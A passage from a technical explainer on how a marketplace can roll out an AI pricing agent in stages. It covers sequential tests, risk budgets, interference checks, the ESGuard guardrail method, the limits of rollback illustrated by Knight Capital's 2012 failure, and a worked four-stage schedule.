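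A platform rarely knows the size of a harm in advance. Uber's rollout system uses a test that allows for this by averaging the likelihood ratio over a range of possible effect sizes.

 In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), the resulting interval for the true effect is

difference in means ± √{[V(V + τ)/τ] × [−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))]},

where V is the variance of the difference in means, τ is the variance of the assumed range of effects, and α is the permitted false-alarm rate. With α at 5%, the interval extends at least 3.03 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test. By Uber's approximate formula, the canary would need about 252,000 orders for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, compared with 157,000 for a single test on a fixed date. If the agent does double harm, though, the alarm comes after about 156,000 orders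 on average.

These tests also assume independent observations. Engineers at Uber found that a sequential test gave false alarms just over 30% of the time under continuous monitoring, because sessions by the same person resemble each other. They reduced the rate to 5% by randomly dividing users into groups, recalculating the average with each group left out, and estimating the variance from the spread of those averages. A marketplace using this method would leave out groups of sellers, or groups of clusters if it randomizes clusters. It should also calculate the expected number of harms from the control group's harm rate on the same day, so that a holiday rush doesn't trigger the alarm.

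The lack of an alarm doesn't show that an agent is safe, so Auto Rollouts, Uber's system for releasing features and automatically reversing faulty ones, also requires a minimum sample. For a measure that averages about 0.8, it needs roughly 18,000 users before it can rule out a change of more than 3% with 90% confidence.

### Uber's three ramps

In Uber's example schedule, 1% of users get a feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. Before the last step, the control group is the same size as the group with the feature. Engineers can follow such a time-based ramp as long as no alarm occurs, or let the results determine the size of each stage.

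A power-based ramp is sized by the number of users the test needs to detect the smallest deterioration that matters. If the observed difference is already larger, the test needs fewer users to confirm it, so the next stage stays small. A risk-based ramp exposes as many users as possible while keeping the probability of exceeding a fixed loss limit under a threshold such as 10%.

Uber's engineers compared the ramps using a week of real data on a measure that averaged 0.7. They ran each ramp 200 times with a harmless feature and 200 times with an artificial change averaging 5%.

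| Ramp | Hours to detect the change | Hours to release a harmless feature | Harmful runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, second stage 5% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, second stage 10% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based ramp exceeded the limit no more often than the slower schedule and was faster in both cases. But only about 10,000 observations were needed to detect the change in this measure. That many marketplace orders contain one serious harm on average, so an adaptive ramp would have almost nothing to respond to in its first days.

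All three ramps also go from 50% to 100% in a single step, so a harm that begins above 50% would appear only after the full release.

### A budget for serious harms

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set a loss budget for the whole rollout. The company chooses the largest total loss it will accept and δ, the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to find the largest group that keeps the risk within this limit. Each stage t gets part of the tolerance, Δₜ, such that

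(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ.

With five equal stages and δ at 5%, each stage has a tolerance of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1.02%. In a normal distribution, this corresponds to 2.32 standard deviations.

Suppose the marketplace accepts 100 extra serious harms over the whole rollout. After 25 days, 27 of the canary's 250,000 orders have ended in serious harm, compared with 25 expected from the control's rate. The estimated extra harm is therefore 2/25 = 0.08 per 10,000 orders, with a standard error of √27/25 ≈ 0.21. Let m be the number of treated orders in the next stage, in units of 10,000. By the end of that stage, the expected number of extra harms is 2 + 0.08m, and its variance is about

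0.0432m² + 2.08m + 25.

The first term comes from uncertainty about the agent's true harm rate. It grows with the square of m because the same error applies to every order. The other terms come from chance variation in the harms that occur with the agent and in those that would have occurred without it. To stay within the budget, the platform needs

2 + 0.08m + 2.32 × √(0.0432m² + 2.08m + 25) ≤ 100.

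The largest m that satisfies this is about 154, or 1.54 million orders, so the platform could give the agent to 22% of sellers for a week.

In simulations with four kinds of outcome, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, when the researchers allowed 5%. It failed to control the risk when the effect worsened at every stage, because it forecasts each stage from the previous ones. A harm that requires two agents worsens in this way. Treated sellers would have 0.01 extra harms per 10,000 orders at a share of 1%, and 0.22 at a share of 22%.

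The method also counts only losses to treated units and assumes no interference. Suppose the agent has no direct effect but has a spillover, γ, of 1 serious harm per 10,000 orders at full rollout. A week at 22% rollout would add 154 serious harms to the market, about 120 of them on control sellers' orders. The treated and control rates would rise equally, so the algorithm would record no loss, although the platform had exceeded its budget by more than 50%.

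The platform can instead budget for the whole market. In the linear model, every 10,000 treated orders add β + γ harms, wherever those harms occur. The canary provides no information about γ, so the platform has to assume a plausible range. If it assumes that γ has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5, it must add 0.25(m + 25)² to the variance. The largest m then falls from 154 to 50, or 7% of a week's orders. A cluster experiment could narrow the range for γ and justify a faster ramp.

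### What changes between stages

The ramp can provide evidence of interference. Without interference, the difference in means should stay about the same as the treated share grows. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a LinkedIn feature that made members easier for advertisers to target. Members with the feature initially saw more ads than members without it, but the difference shrank as more people received it, because advertisers' total budgets barely grew.

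Han and colleagues developed a formal test for such changes. A marketplace could apply it to prices as follows:

1. Take the sellers that had the agent at both the 10% and 25% stages, and match each with a similar seller that had it at neither.
2. Calculate the price difference within each pair at each stage, and then the average change between stages.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap its results from the two stages. Recalculate the average change, and repeat this many times.
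4. Find the share of repetitions in which the average change is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. This is the p-value.

If the difference shrinks in all ten pairs, only 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns of swaps give an average change that large, so the p-value is about 0.2%. LinkedIn runs this test after the 25% stage. It uses the results to decide which experiments most need its more accurate design, which splits the advertising market in two and can run only one experiment at a time.

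The test assumes that a change over time, such as a holiday, affects every seller's outcome equally, and that one stage doesn't affect the next. Suppose the agent adds $2 to the price of a kettle in ordinary weeks and $5 during a holiday rush. If the 25% stage falls during the rush, the test will indicate interference even if no seller affects another. An agent that improves with experience can cause the same error.

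Han and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't need these assumptions. It checks whether results for sellers whose own assignment stayed the same changed with their competitors' assignments. The platform has to guess who competes with whom. A wrong guess makes real interference harder to detect but doesn't cause extra false alarms. In the researchers' simulations, this test had less power than the one that swaps stages.

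The simpler test can't detect a spillover that affects both groups equally, because the difference between them stays the same at every stage. It is more likely to detect harm that requires two agents, because the difference widens from 0.10 per 10,000 orders at the 10% stage to 0.25 at the 25% stage. Neither version accounts for repeated testing, so a platform that ran one after each stage would again raise too many false alarms.

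Li and colleagues, who studied algorithms that learn from shared data, propose watching overall performance instead. If one algorithm appears better, giving it more traffic should raise the overall average. If the average falls, the comparison may have the wrong sign. They showed that if a greedy algorithm looks better only because another algorithm explores for it, the average must fall at some point as the greedy algorithm's share of traffic rises from 0% to 100%. The drop may come late, however, because even a small share of exploring traffic can supply a lot of useful data.

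Their proofs cover learning algorithms, but the same check can detect a pricing agent that has a direct benefit but a harmful spillover. The table uses the earlier example with β = −0.5 and γ = 1.5.

| Treated share | Treated rate per 10,000 orders | Control rate | Serious harms a day, whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.15 | 110 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 150 |

The agent looks safer than the control at both stages, but total harm rises by 40 a day. In the linear model, the full-rollout effect is this increase divided by the change in the treated share, or 40/0.4 = 100 extra harms a day.

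Time trends are a greater danger here because the check compares totals from different weeks, so a holiday rush could look like harm from the agent. The platform can reduce this problem by randomizing the dates on which it expands the agent in each cluster, so that clusters with low and high treated shares can be compared in the same week.

### Forecasting a stage that hasn't happened

Before moving from 25% to 50%, the platform has to predict results at a share it has never observed. Suppose a harm requires three agents, and treated sellers have 1.01 harms per 10,000 orders when the share is 10% and 1.0625 when it is 25%. A straight line through these two points predicts 1.15 at 50%, but the true rate is 1.25.

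Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, developed a method called ESGuard that allows for such errors. It fits straight lines to past results and calculates how wrong a prediction could be if the true relationship is curved. The largest possible error is

(M/2) × Σ |wᵢ| × (sᵢ − s)²,

where M is a limit on the curvature, s is the share in question, sᵢ is an observed share, and wᵢ is the weight of that observation in the prediction. In the example, the weights are 2.67 for the result at 25% and −1.67 for the result at 10%. The correct M is 2, so the error could be as large as

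2.67 × 0.25² + 1.67 × 0.40² = 0.43.

The rate at 50% could therefore be 1.58, above the 1.5 that a margin of 0.5 allows, so the platform should hold the release. If the next stage is 30% instead, the largest error is 0.02 and the rate could be at most 1.10, so the platform can take this smaller step and then predict again. These figures do not include random error, and a limit on curvature does not account for harm that starts suddenly at a certain share.

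Kim and colleagues tested ESGuard on a ride-hailing decision in which a company wants to pay drivers extra in some zones of a city, which can draw drivers away from neighboring zones. ESGuard estimates how each of several plans would affect the zones where riders already wait longest. It subtracts the largest error from curvature and a margin for chance from each estimate. The margin covers all the plans together because the plan that looks best often has a lucky estimate. ESGuard then chooses the plan with the highest estimated gain among those that still meet the guardrail, or recommends no change.

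The simulation used demand and waiting times from 3.1 million trips in New York City, but the researchers invented the effects of the payments. With six months of simulated data, and with losses only in the zones where riders wait longest, ESGuard broke the guardrail in 2 of 3,571 selections, or 0.06%. A less cautious rule, which chose by the estimates alone, broke it in 16%. ESGuard recommended no change in about a quarter of the runs, and its average gain was 176 trips per half hour, compared with 307 for the less cautious rule. With one month of data, ESGuard recommended no change in 76% of the runs.

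This protection depends on knowing who affects whom. ESGuard accounted only for spillovers from neighboring zones. When the simulated spillovers followed trips between distant zones, more than half of its selections broke the guardrail. An optional check for missing spillovers reduced that share only to 40%. When ESGuard used the correct map of trips, its estimates were so uncertain that it recommended no change 98% of the time. Pricing agents that share a model can connect distant sellers in a similar way.

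The guarantee also covers only one decision. A platform that allows a 5% risk at each of five stages could face a total risk as high as 25%, so it should divide its risk tolerance among the stages, as in the method of Li, Mao and Bojinov.

### Switching the agent off

When an alarm stops the release, the platform can return to the old version within minutes, but some effects of the new version remain. Lonkar (2026) notes in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a rollback restores an agent's configuration but can't undo some of its actions in the outside world. A pricing agent's last prices stay on the site until someone changes them. Sellers may still have to honor contracts that an agent signed, and suppliers have already read its false claims.

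The platform can prepare for some of this by limiting the length of contracts during early stages, delaying large orders so that a person can cancel them, and recording every seller's price before the release. It shouldn't restore those prices automatically, because a price from a month ago may be below the seller's current cost. It is safer to withdraw extreme prices immediately and have the seller or the old agent set new ones.

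Rivals' responses are harder to reverse. In the earlier example of a harm that builds up slowly, rivals return to their old behavior only gradually after the agent is switched off. If the agent had been causing 100 extra serious harms a day, about 650 more would occur after the switch-off. The platform should therefore reserve about 6.5 times the current daily harm in its budget. At a treated share of 50%, with 50 extra harms a day, that reserve would be about 325 harms, more than three times the whole budget of 100. If rivals never lower their prices again, a rollback doesn't end the harm.

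A rollback can also fail because the platform doesn't know which version is running where. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, describes what followed. On August 1, incoming orders activated an old function on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had never retested the function. The server sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes.

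While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Doing so activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight lost over $460 million, according to a passage of the order quoted by Courthouse News.

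A marketplace runs two versions side by side throughout a staged rollout, so it faces the same risk at every stage. After every expansion and rollback, it should check which version each seller is actually using. It should test the old agent with current data before relying on it, since the new agent may have changed prices or stored memories that the old one will use. A separate program should block extreme prices whichever version sets them, and each alarm should go to a named person with authority to stop the release.

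### A schedule for the 20,000 sellers

The following schedule applies these rules to the new pricing agent. The marketplace has 200 clusters of 100 competing sellers, and ten clusters keep the old version throughout. The last column assumes that the agent would double serious harm at full rollout, that harm grows in proportion to the treated share, and that nobody stops the release during the stage.

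| Stage | Sellers with the agent | Length | Harm that the stage can reveal | Extra serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 individual sellers (1%) | 25 days | Harm to the agent's own buyers | 25 |
| 2 | 10 whole clusters (5%) | 10 days | Large effects on prices when rivals all have the agent | 50 |
| 3 | 100 clusters (50%) | 8 days | Smaller effects on prices, and a doubling of serious harm | 400 |
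| 4 | 190 clusters (95%), in randomly chosen weeks | 8 weeks | Harm that reaches every cluster | About 2,660 |

In stage 1, the platform compares the canary's total number of serious harms with the sequential limits every day. On day 25, the alarm triggers at 41. The agent passes the guardrail with a margin of 0.5 if it has 27 or fewer, and the platform holds the release if it has 28 to 40. The platform can't keep retesting until the agent passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. To allow a second attempt, the platform has to plan both in advance and divide the 5% error rate between them, which lowers the passing limit for the first attempt from 27 to 25.

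Before stage 2, the platform turns the agent off for the original 200 sellers and waits for prices to settle, so that the control clusters contain no agents. The ten treated clusters receive 500,000 orders in ten days, the most the budget allows after accounting for possible spillover. Every seller in these clusters has the agent, so the stage can reveal harm that requires several agents, and 95% of the market remains untreated. Even if clusters differ little, the stage has only about a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm. The platform should therefore look mainly at prices and at orders that cost more than 1.5 times the usual amount.

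Stage 3 can detect a doubling of harm with 80% power if the intracluster correlation is no higher than about 0.0004. An agent that doubles harm would use up the rest of the 100-harm budget in half a day, so the platform's managers would have to approve a larger budget or expand through 20 and 50 clusters first. They should also review late complaints from stage 1.

Stage 4 tests for harms that pass between clusters through a shared model or national prices. At the start of each week, a coin flip decides whether the agent is on or off in all 190 clusters. The platform compares only the last day of each week because, by then, enough of the slowly building harm described earlier would have appeared to exceed the margin. The ten clusters that never receive the agent help show whether harm persists during weeks when the agent is off.

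The four stages take 99 days, not counting the pauses between them, while the simulated releases at Uber took two to three days. The agent's maker may want to replace the underlying model during that time. The platform should either keep the version fixed until the schedule ends or return to stage 1 with the new model, because results from the old model may not apply to it.
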